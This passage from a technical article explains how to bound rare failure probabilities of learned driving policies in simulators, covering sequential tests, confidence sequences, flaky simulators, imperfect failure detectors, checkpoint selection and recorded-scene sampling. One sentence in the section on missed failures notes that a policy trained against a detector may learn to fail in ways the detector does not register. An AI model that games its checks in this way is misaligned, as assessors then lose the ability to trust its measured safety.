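A policy that did not pass at the first opportunity passes at the second if it has failed exactly once, and that failure came in the first 2,995 runs. The probability of this is 2,995 × 0.001 × 0.999^4741, or 2.6%, which brings the total probability of passing by the second opportunity to 7.6%.

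Using the upper end of the two-sided interval only delays the problem. The probability of an error on that side is 2.5% at the first opportunity, but the cumulative probability exceeds 5% by the fourth.

With an unlimited budget, the policy would be certain to pass eventually. The distance between the estimate and the upper limit shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. By the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest chance deviations of the estimate from p shrink slightly more slowly, so one of them eventually pushes the limit below p. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) use this law in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* to analyze a class of intervals that includes Clopper-Pearson. They prove that if the permitted error is small enough, there are some true values that an endless series of such intervals is certain to exclude at least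 once.

### Fixing the number of runs, in one stage or two

The simplest fix is to choose the number of runs in advance and check the limit only once, after they finish. An assessor who plans 10,000 runs can pass the policy if at most 4 fail. The probability of passing a policy that fails more often than permitted is then below 5%, but a policy that fails at half the permitted rate passes only 44% of the time.

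If the user wants an interval of a given width instead, the software can calculate a sufficient number of runs. The Clopper-Pearson interval is widest when half the runs fail, so a number large enough for this case is enough for every case. Budde and colleagues calculate that a half-width of 0.01 at 95% confidence takes 9,701 runs, compared with 18,445 for the Okamoto bound. They recommend this calculation and have built it into their tool, modes.

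For rare failures, a half-width of 0.01 is too wide to be useful because it is ten times the limit that the assessor wants to check. McGrath and Burke (2024), in *Binomial Confidence Intervals for Rare Events*, argue that the margin of error should be set relative to the proportion. A half-width of 0.0005 would be more suitable here, but guaranteeing it even at a failure rate of one half takes about 3.8 million runs, although nobody expects a rate that high.

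A two-stage scheme avoids most of this waste. The assessor uses part of the permitted error probability to compute an interval for p from a pilot sample, then plans the main sample for the value in that interval that requires the most runs. For example, 1,000 pilot runs without a failure show with 99% confidence that p is below 0.0046. If the assessor uses the remaining 4% for the main sample, roughly 80,000 fresh runs are enough for a half-width of 0.0005.

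Jegourel and colleagues combine Clopper-Pearson intervals with an inequality by Pascal Massart that requires fewer runs when p is far from one half. By their formula, a half-width of 0.01 takes 3,725 runs if p is 0.05, about a fifth of the Okamoto figure. (They print 3,283, which results from reversing two signs in the formula.)

### Correcting for repeated looks

An assessor who wants to stop early can also use a stricter confidence level at each look. Jesse Frey proposed calculating in advance the level that brings the overall coverage back to the desired value. Budde and colleagues consider this sound but report that the calculation is already very hard at sample sizes of about 100 to 1,000. Chen and Chen describe a similar method that controls the coverage with a single tuning parameter. They use an algorithm that bounds the coverage over ranges of p. They warn against checking it only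 at selected values, because it jumps between them.

The calculation is much easier for a single threshold and a few scheduled opportunities to pass. Because a policy with a higher p is always less likely to pass, the assessor only needs to check p = 0.001. Suppose the assessor allows three opportunities and rejects the policy if it doesn't pass at any of them. Reducing the error probability at each from 5% to 2.55% brings the total chance of a wrong pass just below 5%. The policy then passes after 3,668 clean runs, after about 5,550 runs with one failure, or after about 7,200 runs with two. The R package by Kirk and Fay, *Exact Binary Sequential Designs and Analysis*, creates such stopping boundaries and calculates exact confidence intervals for tests that end at them.

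In *Optimal Stopping for Interval Estimation in Bernoulli Trials*, Yaacoub, Moustakides and Mei (2017) minimise the average number of runs needed for an interval of fixed width. Their coverage guarantee is an average over a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of p was before the test, and they point out that it need not hold for each individual value. A safety assessor cannot rely on such an average, because good coverage for policies that fail half the time could offset poor coverage for policies that fail about once in 1,000 runs.

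### Confidence sequences

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each run, that are all correct at once with the stated probability. An ordinary interval has that guarantee only for one number of runs chosen in advance. *Confidence Horizons* (2026) explains that with a confidence sequence, an analyst can keep recalculating the interval and decide when to stop based on the results. The assessor may pass the policy as soon as the upper limit drops below 0.001, because the pass can be wrong only if at least one interval is wrong.

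One way to construct such a sequence is to divide the permitted error among the runs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of neural networks, assigns the n-th interval an error probability of 6 × delta/(π² × n²), which adds up to delta over infinitely many intervals. It computes each interval with Hoeffding's inequality, a bound for averages of quantities with a limited range. The method is valid, but it would take about 18.8 million clean runs to show that p is below 0.001, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the large chance variation that occurs when p is near one half, and the count of a rare failure varies much less. With Clopper-Pearson intervals and the same division of the error, about 24,400 clean runs are enough.

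Dividing the error also treats each look as a separate experiment, although consecutive intervals share almost all their data. Kueffner and colleagues avoid this loss by testing every candidate value of p with a likelihood ratio, much as the SPRT tests one. The evidence against each candidate q starts at 1. After each run, they multiply it by the forecast probability of the observed outcome divided by that outcome's probability under q. The forecast may use all earlier runs but not the current one. If q is the true value, the evidence is a martingale, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 1/delta is at most delta. The confidence sequence consists of all candidates whose evidence has not exceeded that level.

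A bad forecast makes the sequence less efficient but not invalid. Kueffner and colleagues propose two kinds of forecast. The first uses the share of failures observed so far, which is a poor choice for rare failures if applied literally. If every run so far has been clean, it gives the next failure a probability of zero. When a failure then occurs, the evidence against every candidate drops to zero permanently. The second, the Beta test, starts from a beta-distributed prior and updates it after each run, so it never rules out a failure.

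The number of clean runs needed depends considerably on the prior. Kueffner and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, to avoid tailoring the method to their test cases. With this prior, n clean runs raise the evidence against q to 1/((n + 1) × (1 − q)^n), and excluding every value from 0.001 upwards takes 12,417 clean runs. A prior with parameters 1 and 1,000, whose mean is about 1 in 1,000, reduces this to 4,741. A forecast fixed at 0.0005 turns the test for q = 0.001 into the strict SPRT, which needs 5,987.

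| Method | Clean runs needed for a pass | When the policy may pass |
|---|---|---|
| Clopper-Pearson, fixed number of runs | 2,995 | After the last planned run |
| Clopper-Pearson, corrected for three opportunities | 3,668 | At three scheduled points |
| Beta test, prior mean about 1 in 1,000 | 4,741 | At any time |
| Strict SPRT with p0 = 0.0005 | 5,987 | At any time |
| Beta test, uniform prior | 12,417 | At any time |
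| Clopper-Pearson, error divided among all runs | about 24,400 | At any time |
| Hoeffding, error divided among all runs | about 18.8 million | At any time |

The assessor has to choose the prior before the test, since adjusting it to the results would again let them select a favourable answer. A prior concentrated on small values is reasonable for a policy that has already performed well in development. If that expectation is wrong, the test takes longer, but the limit on false passes still holds.

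Kueffner and colleagues developed these sequences for a harder problem, in which the tester knows a system's possible transitions but must estimate their probabilities while choosing which actions to try. Most earlier work on this problem reused the full error allowance each time it recalculated its intervals, which invalidates the published proofs. The only other sound approach they knew of divided the allowance correctly on paper, but a bug kept its original code from doing so. Their new methods needed on average about 50 times fewer samples than their reimplementation of that approach. That gain partly reflects a better strategy for choosing what to sample, so an assessor who only counts failed runs should not expect a similar improvement from the confidence sequence alone.

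## What must a simulator provide when there is no formal model?

Reijsbergen and colleagues require a probability measure over the runs, a verdict on each run in finite time, and a rule for every open choice. Even formal models can fail to meet the last two conditions. A simulation may never end if the property has no time limit, and a model may leave the order of simultaneous events open. The statistics also require independent runs, correct verdicts and a system that stays the same during the test. A tool that simulates a fixed model provides these with almost no extra work, but a driving simulator does not.

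### A distribution to draw from

In a simulator, the sampling distribution comes from the code that sets up each scene and from the simulation's random numbers. The assessor does not need a formula for this distribution but must be able to draw from it as often as necessary.

*Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, uses a random scenario generator in MetaDrive and a fixed benchmark in CARLA. In MetaDrive, random seeds were used to generate 1,500 road layouts from straights, curves, intersections and roundabouts, with a few other vehicles on each piece of road. Such a generator defines a sampling distribution, although not necessarily a realistic one. The benchmark in CARLA, which runs on a game engine, has 220 routes, each about 150 metres long and with one dangerous event, such as a pedestrian stepping out from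 between parked cars. The share of these routes that a policy fails is useful for comparing policies, but it isn't a failure probability, because the benchmark doesn't specify how often each route occurs. An assessor has to decide that, and picking routes uniformly at random assumes that each makes up 1/220 of all driving.

According to *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023), most research on testing driving systems uses search or fuzzing algorithms. Search algorithms use the results of earlier runs to steer later ones towards failures. They find faults well, but their runs do not come from a fixed distribution, so the failure count cannot be used to compute a Clopper-Pearson interval or run an SPRT.

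### Choices without probabilities

A timed automaton may specify only that a component acts within two seconds, without specifying how likely each delay is. By default, UPPAAL-SMC then draws the delay from a uniform distribution if the component has a latest time to act, and otherwise from an exponential distribution with a rate that the user sets.

These defaults can substantially change the computed probability. David, Larsen and colleagues, in *Statistical Model Checking for Networks of Priced Timed Automata*, consider two components, one that acts within 1 time unit and one that acts within 2. They ask how likely it is that the faster component acts first and both finish within 2 time units. With independent uniform delays, the probability is 0.75. If the two components are merged into a single automaton that allows exactly the same timings, the tool draws one delay and randomly picks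 which component acts, and the probability drops to 0.50. If the components stay separate but the slower one has an exponential delay with a mean of 2, the probability is about 0.42 (the paper prints 0.41). If the components were two cars approaching the same gap, the computed chance that the faster one goes first would depend on whether the engineer modelled them as one automaton or two.

In their tutorial, David and colleagues describe statistical model checking as a way to evaluate a given controller in a given stochastic environment. A trained driving policy is such a controller, but it controls only its own car. A traffic model has to supply the behaviour of other drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and the resulting statistical bound holds only for that traffic model.

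Suppose every run includes an oncoming driver who may or may not yield. The policy crashes in 1 of 5,000 runs if the driver yields and in 1 of 100 if not. If 5% of drivers in the traffic model refuse to yield, the failure probability is 0.00069 and the policy meets the limit of 1 in 1,000. At 10%, the failure probability is 0.00118 and the policy exceeds the limit. The policy reaches the limit when about 8% of drivers refuse to yield. More runs would estimate either failure probability more precisely, but the assessor needs evidence about real drivers to choose between 5% and 10%.

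The assessor should therefore report the traffic model, including any default settings, along with the bound. In the CARLA and MetaDrive experiments, a built-in simulator module controlled the other road users, and the MetaDrive runs used its default traffic density. A software developer's default is a well-defined rule and meets the mathematical requirements, but it is no more likely to be realistic than UPPAAL-SMC's uniform delays.

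### Deep statistical model checking

*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) applies statistical model checking to a neural network that steers a vehicle. The environment is a Markov decision process, which specifies the actions available in each state and the probability of each next state for every action. Because the network chooses the actions, only the random transitions remain, and a statistical model checker can sample the resulting process. The checker only needs to query the network, so it can treat the network as a black box.

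The task was Racetrack, a grid game in which a vehicle has to reach a goal line without hitting a wall. At each step, the vehicle can change its velocity by at most one unit along each axis. Each action had a 20% chance of failing and leaving the velocity unchanged, to imitate a slippery road. The network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons each. Its input was 15 numbers, including the vehicle's exact position and velocity and its distance to the nearest wall in eight directions. For each starting cell on the map, the checker estimated the probability of a crash to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

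The crash probability was mostly below 0.1 on the smallest track, but above 0.5 on large parts of the other two. The analysis also revealed a fault that the training statistics did not show. Between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes on one track, the average reward rose slightly, but the chance of reaching the goal from an area near the start fell below 25%.

The method scaled well. On a version of the track with almost 150 million states, it needed hardly any more runs per starting cell than on the original. The time per cell grew in proportion to the size of the map, mainly because each run took longer.

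Gros and colleagues replaced only the driver with a learned policy. A formal model supplied the road, the effect of each action and the 20% chance of slipping, and there was no other traffic. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) notes that the method can verify a black-box policy but requires a formal, executable model of the decision problem. A camera-driven policy would also need a function that turns each model state into an image, or at least into the objects the image would show, which Gros and colleagues leave to future work.

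The formal model also let an exhaustive checker calculate the best result that any policy could achieve. Raising the chance of slipping to 50% made the network do much worse on most of the track, and comparing it with the best possible result showed how much of the decline came from the network and how much was unavoidable. A simulator provides no such reference, so the assessor learns how often a policy crashes but not whether a better policy could have avoided those crashes.

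The statistical part carries over to a simulator unchanged, but an assessor testing for rare failures would need far more precise estimates.

### Sampling strategies for the other drivers

An assessor who does not trust any single traffic model might look for the worst one. D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling*, describe a technique that could help. A strategy is a rule that fixes the choice in every state. They represent each strategy by a single 32-bit number, because storing the full rule for billions of states would take too much memory. When a run reaches a state with k possible actions, the program applies a hash function to the number and the state together, divides the result by k, and uses the remainder to select the action. Because the hash function is repeatable, the same number always produces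 the same choice in the same state. The user draws many numbers at random and performs statistical model checking for each.

In traffic, each number would stand for one way the other drivers might behave. If the policy's failure probability under one of these strategies is at least 0.004, the worst-case probability is also at least 0.004. But the worst strategy may be one the user never drew, so the method cannot give an upper bound on the worst case in finite time. D'Argenio and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of sampling with constant memory. A safety assessor can therefore use strategy sampling to show that a policy is too dangerous under some traffic behaviour, but not that it is safe under every behaviour.

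Testing many strategies also produces more false alarms. If the policy is safe enough under all of 100 strategies and the assessor allows a 5% false-alarm probability for each, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 99.4%. Dividing the 5% equally among the strategies, 0.05% each, brings the total back to 5%. The false-pass limit needs no such correction if the policy has to pass under every strategy, because a policy that is too dangerous under one of them passes that test at most 5% of the time.

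Driving simulators pose two further problems for this technique. First, positions and speeds are continuous, so the same state almost never recurs, and a tiny rounding difference changes the hash completely. Without a coarser description of the state, each strategy would amount to random behaviour. Second, the set of strategies must exclude those in which other drivers deliberately ram the car, because no policy could pass against them. Someone therefore still has to decide which behaviour is plausible, though they no longer have to specify how frequent it is.

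### Seeds, resets and shared computers

A statistical model checker starts each run from the model's initial state and uses the next numbers in its random stream. In a simulator, a seed usually determines the random numbers, so two runs with the same scene and seed should be identical. If ten computers each simulate the same scene with seeds 1 to 300, they produce 3,000 results but only 300 different runs. A policy with a failure probability of 0.001 then has a 74% chance of showing no failures, compared with 5% for 3,000 independent runs.

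A simulator can also carry vehicles or weather settings over from one run to the next, and a policy that stores information from earlier camera frames may start a run with information from the previous one. Restarting both the simulator and the policy before each run prevents this but takes time. A faster option is to check for carryover by simulating the same set of scenes after a restart and again at the end of a long session, then comparing how often the policy fails.

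The computer running the simulation can affect the results. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), which studies a small mobile robot with a neural controller, lists fluctuations in the network's computing time and communication delays among the reasons why the same test can end differently. If the simulated world does not wait for the network's output, a busy computer makes the car react later. The sampling distribution then depends on the hardware, and runs that share a processor are no longer independent because they slow each other down. Many simulators offer a synchronous mode, in which the simulated world pauses until every component has finished its step. This removes the dependence on computing speed if the developers have implemented it correctly.

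### Simulators that do not repeat themselves

Some simulators produce different runs even with the same seed. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) studied the causes in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*. Game engines perform many calculations in parallel to produce images quickly, and the order in which these finish can vary. A different order can shift a vehicle slightly, and the difference grows as the traffic reacts.

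A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails although nothing has changed. Amini and colleagues repeated randomly generated tests in five combinations of simulator and driving system. Between 1% and 74% of the tests were flaky, depending on the combination and the requirement. In one CARLA scene, the car avoided a cyclist in one repetition and hit the cyclist in another, and both runs looked realistic. In another scene, the car drove normally once, but in a later repetition it left the road for no apparent reason, crossed a car park and crashed into a building. A driving system that used a single network from sensors to controls had considerably more flaky tests than one built from separate modules.

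Osikowicz and colleagues ran each scenario ten times. In CARLA, the results varied for 96 of the 220 routes (43.6%), and collisions with other vehicles were among the least repeatable outcomes. In MetaDrive, the results varied for only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. The two experiments used different policies and roads, so they do not directly compare the simulators. The researchers classify a scenario as flaky whenever the number of violations changes between runs, so a route with one collision in some runs and two in others is flaky even though every run fails. The share of CARLA routes that switch between passing and failing may therefore be lower than 43.6%.

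In a comparison of recorded sensor data and driving commands, two repetitions of the same route diverged at some point on all 220 CARLA routes, and almost immediately on 217 of them. This suggests that the simulator does not set up the scene in exactly the same way each time, so repairing the setup might make most of the runs repeatable.

Flakiness makes it hard to reproduce a crash and find its cause, but it does not by itself invalidate a bound on the failure probability. If a scene leads to a crash in 30% of runs on average, its crash probability is 0.3, and the failure probability p is the average of these probabilities over all the scenes that the assessor might draw. The SPRT and the Clopper-Pearson interval remain valid if each run uses a newly drawn scene and the unwanted randomness is independent from run to run and does not change over time. This randomness is then part of the sampling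 distribution, though the next software update may alter it.

The usual ways of dealing with flaky tests do more damage. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and that the researchers discarded them from the dataset. Discarding them is reasonable for training a program to predict test results, but in a safety assessment it could remove the scenes that matter. If 1% of scenes are flaky and the policy crashes in one in ten runs from them, those scenes alone contribute 0.001 to the failure probability, the most the limit allows.

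*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes repeating failed tests in two simulators and keeping only those that fail often enough in both. This works well for finding scenes that reliably cause a crash, but an assessor who counted only these confirmed failures would almost never count a scene that causes a crash half the time. Amini and colleagues instead kept the worst result of several repetitions and found between 12 and 888 more failures than with single runs. That is useful for finding faults, but it would overstate the failure probability. An unbiased estimate requires one planned run for each newly drawn scene, with the first result kept whatever it is.

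### Wrong verdicts

With a formal model, the tool can determine from the states whether a run satisfies the property. A simulator needs a program that recognises failures, and rules for runs that end unexpectedly. The benchmark software for CARLA, for instance, marks a run as failed if the car does not reach its destination within a time limit. The assessor also needs a rule for runs in which the simulator itself crashes. Counting these runs as failures is safe, but leaving them out is valid only if the crashes are unrelated to dangerous driving, and a violent collision might make the physics engine break down.

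The program that detects failures can be wrong too. Osikowicz and colleagues mention a known fault in the collision detection of the CARLA version they used. Younes and Simmons modified the SPRT to handle verdicts that may be wrong. They needed this for properties that contain another statement about probability, because checking a single run against such a property requires a further statistical test, which may err.

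Suppose that the detector misses at most a share m of the failed runs and reports at most a share f of the clean runs as failures. If the true failure probability is p, the probability r that a run produces a reported failure satisfies

p × (1 − m) ≤ r ≤ p + (1 − p) × f

Each of the two tested values, p0 and p1, thus becomes an interval of possible reporting rates. The modified test calculates the likelihood ratio R with the rates least favourable to the verdict. To pass a policy, it uses the rate in p1's interval that makes the reports most likely and the rate in p0's interval that makes them least likely, and R must still be below the lower threshold. To reject a policy, it makes the opposite choice of rates, and R must still be above the upper threshold.

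With a good detector, the number of additional runs is moderate. If it misses at most 10% of failures and raises a false alarm in at most 1 of 10,000 clean runs, the intervals for the earlier values p0 = 0.0005 and p1 = 0.001 are 0.00045 to 0.00060 and 0.00090 to 0.00110. A policy with no reported failures then passes after 9,806 runs instead of 5,885.

With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 500, twice the failure rate that the assessor wants to rule out, the test never reaches a decision, whatever the results, even after a million runs without a report. Even if the detector misses nothing, the intervals run from 0.0005 to 0.0025 and from 0.0010 to 0.0030, so a reporting rate of 0.002 lies in both. The best-fitting rate in p1's interval fits the results at least as well as 0.002 does, and the worst-fitting rate in p0's interval fits them at most as well, so the ratio for a pass can never fall below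 1. By the same argument, the ratio for a rejection can never rise above 1. The same problem arises once the false-alarm rate reaches about 0.0005, the distance between p0 and p1.

Ignoring false alarms would be unfair to the developer. If the detector's true false-alarm rate is 1 in 500 clean runs, a perfect policy has a 0.25% chance of completing 2,995 runs without a report. In principle, the assessor can subtract the false alarms. If their rate is known to be exactly 0.002, an ordinary SPRT can distinguish reporting rates of 0.0025 and 0.0030, but it needs about 60,000 runs on average for a policy at p0, compared with 17,300 with a perfect detector. An error in the assumed rate can also cause the test to pass an unsafe policy. If the true rate is only 0.0015, a policy with p = 0.001 produces reports at a rate of 0.0025 and passes about 95% of the time.

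A safety assessor can take the simpler option of using only the left-hand inequality, p × (1 − m) ≤ r. It holds at any false-alarm rate because false alarms can only increase the number of reports. If the assessor shows that r is below 0.001 × (1 − m), then p is below 0.001. With misses of up to 10%, this takes 3,328 runs without a report instead of 2,995. The false-pass limit then remains valid despite false alarms, which harm only the developer.

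Someone can review the recording of every reported failure to avoid rejecting good policies. This is not much work, since a perfect policy would produce about 12 false alarms in 5,885 runs. The reviewers need fixed rules, because any real failure they dismiss counts as a miss. Runs like the one in which the car drove into a building are hard to classify, because the cause may be a simulator error or the network's reaction to an unusual image. The assessor should decide how to treat such runs before seeing how many there are.

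Missed failures are harder to deal with, because finding them can mean watching thousands of runs that the detector marked as clean. The miss rate also depends on how the policy fails. A detector that works well for head-on collisions may overlook light contact with a cyclist. If the developer used the same detector to reward or penalise the policy in training, the policy may have learned to fail in ways that the detector does not register. A second detector that was not used in training would offer some protection.

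### Choosing among policies and retraining them

The guarantees also assume that the assessor chose the policy without looking at the test runs. Unlike a formal model, a learned policy often changes in response to test results.

Developers usually save copies of the network, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints, each with a failure probability of exactly 0.001, and tests each with 10,000 runs. If passing requires at most four failures, each checkpoint has a 2.9% chance of passing. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 45%. The best checkpoint will typically show about five failures, but its expected number in the next 10,000 runs is ten. Its Clopper-Pearson interval does not correct for the developer having selected the luckiest of 20 checkpoints.

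Retraining a policy on its failed runs and then testing it on the same runs is worse. Suppose a policy fails in 30 of 3,000 runs, and the developer trains it on those 30 scenes until it passes them all. If it still handles the other 2,970 scenes as before, it has no failures in the second test, and the one-sided 95% upper limit on its failure probability falls just below 0.001. But the policy may have memorised 30 solutions and still fail in about 1% of new scenes. In that case, the second test was certain to find no failures, so its false-pass probability was 100%, not 5%.

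Developers commonly alternate between testing a policy and retraining it. In *ROVER*, Sakano, An and colleagues (2025) formalised this loop with a regulator who tests a black-box policy against rules about its behaviour over time and advises the designer on what to improve. In one experiment, they generated 100 runs of a policy for a racing video game, changed the training reward based on the results, and tested the retrained policy. Across six rules in two settings, the share of runs that satisfied a rule rose by an average of 43.8%. Such a loop can improve a policy, but even 100 fresh runs without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure probability is below about 3%. Gros and colleagues likewise suggest that engineers run the acceptance tests themselves and retrain the network if it fails. Their checker draws new random events for each run, so the network cannot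 memorise the test, but repeated attempts still raise the chance that an inadequate network passes by luck.

The simplest remedy is to use fresh runs for the final test. The developer can choose among the 20 checkpoints by any method, freeze the chosen one and test it on 2,995 new runs. The false-pass limit holds because the new runs had no influence on the choice. This also works after retraining, even if the developer studied the earlier failures closely.

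If the assessor uses the same runs for selection and approval, the permitted error of 5% has to cover all 20 candidates. That leaves 0.25% for each, so a checkpoint needs 5,989 clean runs to pass. All 20 can drive through the same 5,989 scenes, because the error probabilities add up to at most 5% even if the results are not independent. The traffic strategies needed no such correction for false passes because the policy had to pass under all of them, whereas here one false pass among the 20 checkpoints is enough for a wrong approval.

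In practice, nobody knows in advance how many versions a developer will submit. D'Argenio and colleagues face the same problem when they sample batches of strategies until the user stops the program, so they give each batch a fixed fraction of the remaining error allowance. If the assessor does the same for successive versions of a policy, giving each version half of what remains, the chance of ever passing a version that is too dangerous stays below 5%.

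| Version | Permitted false-pass probability | Clean runs needed for a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 3,688 |
| 2 | 1.25% | 4,380 |
| 3 | 0.625% | 5,073 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 9,923 |

The number of runs required grows slowly, by about 693 for each new version, so a developer can test many versions. But the assessor has to count every version tested, including those the developer withdrew after a bad result. Each version also needs fresh runs. A simulator that generates its own scenes can supply these without limit, whereas one that replays recorded sensor data will eventually run out of scenes the developer has not seen.

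## What is bounded when the sensor inputs come from a finite sample?

Some driving simulators build their images from recordings of real drives, so the real perception stack can process them. In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) train a neural network on recordings of about 20 seconds each to render the scene from new positions. At each step, the network renders the images the cameras would take from the car's current position, the policy uses them to plan a path, and a vehicle model computes where the car moves next. The car can therefore leave the recorded path, but the number of recordings is finite. According to NVIDIA, its simulator AlpaSim shipped with roughly 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each, or about five hours of driving.

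A test on a finite sample of recorded scenes involves two failure probabilities, the average over those scenes and the average over the population they came from, such as all the situations a company's cars could have recorded. More runs on the same scenes narrow the interval only for the average over those scenes.

### Two thousand scenes and a million clean runs

Suppose the assessor draws 2,000 scenes independently from the population and simulates each one 500 times with different random numbers, and none of the million runs fails. The zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper limit of about 3 in a million, far below 1 in 1,000. This limit is valid for the 2,000 scenes.

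The bound does not hold for the population of scenes from which the sample was drawn. Suppose 1 in 1,000 scenes contains a type of trailer that the network never recognises, and the policy always crashes in these scenes and never in others. Its failure probability is then 0.001. The chance that a sample of 2,000 scenes includes no such trailer is 0.999^2000, or 13.5%, and in that case no run crashes. The false-pass probability is therefore 13.5% instead of 5%.

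To find the correct limit, let q be the failure probability of a single scene. The policy completes 500 runs of this scene without a failure with probability (1 − q)^500, which is never more than 1 − q. Averaged over the population, this is at most 1 − p, so the probability that all 2,000 scenes stay clean is at most (1 − p)^2000. The zero-failure formula therefore applies with the number of scenes in place of the number of runs:

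p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 0.0015.

The number of runs per scene does not appear in the result, so a million runs of each scene would give the same limit.

No other method can guarantee a smaller upper limit from the same sample without further assumptions. If slightly less than 0.15% of scenes always fail and the rest never do, more than 5% of samples of 2,000 scenes will contain no failures. These samples look the same as samples from a population with no failing scenes. A method that reported an upper limit below the true failure rate for every failure-free sample would therefore be wrong more than 5% of the time. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the assessor needs 2,995 failure-free scenes.

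Sequential tests have the same problem. In *Realized versus Population Reliability*, Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe (2026) studied repeated answers from a language model, where each question corresponds to a scene. They prove that a standard sequential test remains valid for the question being tested but not for the average over all questions. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the model's most likely answer had on average less than a 50% chance of appearing. A test with a 5% error limit, applied to repeated answers to one problem at a time, still certified a majority answer for 24% of the problems. Those verdicts may well be right for those problems, but they do not support a claim about the average. When the researchers counted each problem as one observation, the test did not certify the model.

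### One run per scene

As with flaky scenes, drawing a new scene for every run makes the exact binomial analysis valid again, because each run then fails independently with probability p. The budget is now measured in scenes.

Existing collections are small by this standard. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted the driver-assistance program openpilot and tested it once on each of 433 AlpaSim scenes. It scored zero on about 35, for instance because it left the road or caused a collision. Even a perfect result on 433 independently drawn scenes would only put p below 0.7%. *Instant NuRec* (2026), which presents a fast method for reconstructing scenes, uses 140 scenes with six runs each. If all 840 runs were clean, treating them as independent would give a limit of 0.36%, but 140 scenes support only 2.1%. A fixed set of scenes is enough for that experiment, which compared policies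 across two simulators.

An assessor who already has repeated runs of each scene can treat the share that failed as a single observation. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe build their corrected test on such averages, and the strict SPRT can use them too. If half of a scene's runs fail, the scene multiplies the evidence for safety by a factor halfway between the factor for a clean run and the factor for a failed run. The expected factor at p1 is still 1, so the false-pass limit holds. The policy then needs 5,987 clean scenes to pass.

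### Dividing effort between new scenes and repeated runs

Two sources of variation make an estimate of p uncertain: scenes differ in how dangerous they are, and chance affects each run of a scene. With m scenes and k runs of each, the variance of the estimated failure probability is

Var = B/m + W/(m × k),

where B is the variance of q between scenes and W is the average of q × (1 − q), the variance within a scene. Together they add up to p × (1 − p). Repeated runs reduce only the second term.

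The share of the total variance that lies between scenes, B/(B + W), is also the correlation between two runs of the same scene, which statisticians call the intraclass correlation, rho. The average of k runs of one scene has the same variance as the average of k/(1 + (k − 1) × rho) independent runs, a number that never exceeds 1/rho. For the two sets of mathematics problems that Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe used, rho was 0.44 and 0.48, so even an unlimited number of answers to one problem would reduce the variance only slightly more than two independent answers.

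The table shows four ways a policy can have a failure probability of 0.001 and how informative a million runs on 2,000 scenes are in each case.

| Where the failures occur | rho | Equivalent number of independent runs | Chance that all million runs are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 scenes always fails | 1 | 2,000 | 13.5% |
| 1 in 500 scenes fails half the time | 0.50 | about 4,000 | 1.8% |
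| 1 in 100 scenes fails in a tenth of runs | 0.10 | about 19,800 | about 2 in a billion |
| Every scene fails in 1 in 1,000 runs | 0 | 1,000,000 | practically zero |

If simulation time is the only cost, one run per scene gives the smallest variance. But a new scene may cost much more than a run. If obtaining a scene costs as much as c runs, the best number of runs per scene is about

k = √(c × (1 − rho)/rho).

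*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) applies this rule to tests of language models on programming problems. The variance within a problem was 0.28 times the variance between problems, so repetition became worthwhile once a new problem required more resources than about 3.5 runs. For driving, *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) gives a reconstruction time of one to two hours per scene for one benchmark. If reconstruction takes 90 minutes, a run takes one minute and rho is 0.1, the optimum is about 29 runs per scene. Faster reconstruction, as in *Instant NuRec*, lowers this number.

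However, the formula requires a value for rho, which an assessor cannot estimate when the policy is good. If p is 0.001, a pilot test with three runs of each of 100 scenes has at least a 74% chance of showing no failure, and runs without failures contain no information about how failures cluster. A guarantee therefore has to allow for rho = 1, where repeated runs of a scene add nothing to the guarantee. Repeats are still useful for finding faults, since a scene that fails in a tenth of runs has a 95% chance of failing at least once in 29.

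Repeated runs also help rank policies on a fixed set of scenes. In NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a competition for driving policies, the organisers planned one or two extra evaluation runs per finalist to reduce the variance of the results. The extra runs make the ranking on those scenes more reliable, but they add no new scenes.

### Scenes from the same drive or city

The 2,000 scenes in the example were drawn independently, but a real collection usually contains many scenes from each drive, and scenes from the same drive are correlated. The formula for repeated runs still applies, with drives in place of scenes. If the 2,000 scenes come from 100 drives of 20 scenes each, and the results of two scenes from the same drive have a correlation of 0.2, each drive provides as much information as about 4.2 independent scenes, and the whole collection as much as about 417.

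An assessor who does not know this correlation has to allow for drives in which every scene fails, for example because of dirt on the lens. If no failures are observed, the assessor can then conclude only that p is below about 3%, the limit for 100 independent observations. Taking one scene from each of 2,995 independently chosen drives would avoid the problem. Poh and colleagues account for the correlation in their uncertainty estimates by resampling whole drives instead of single scenes.

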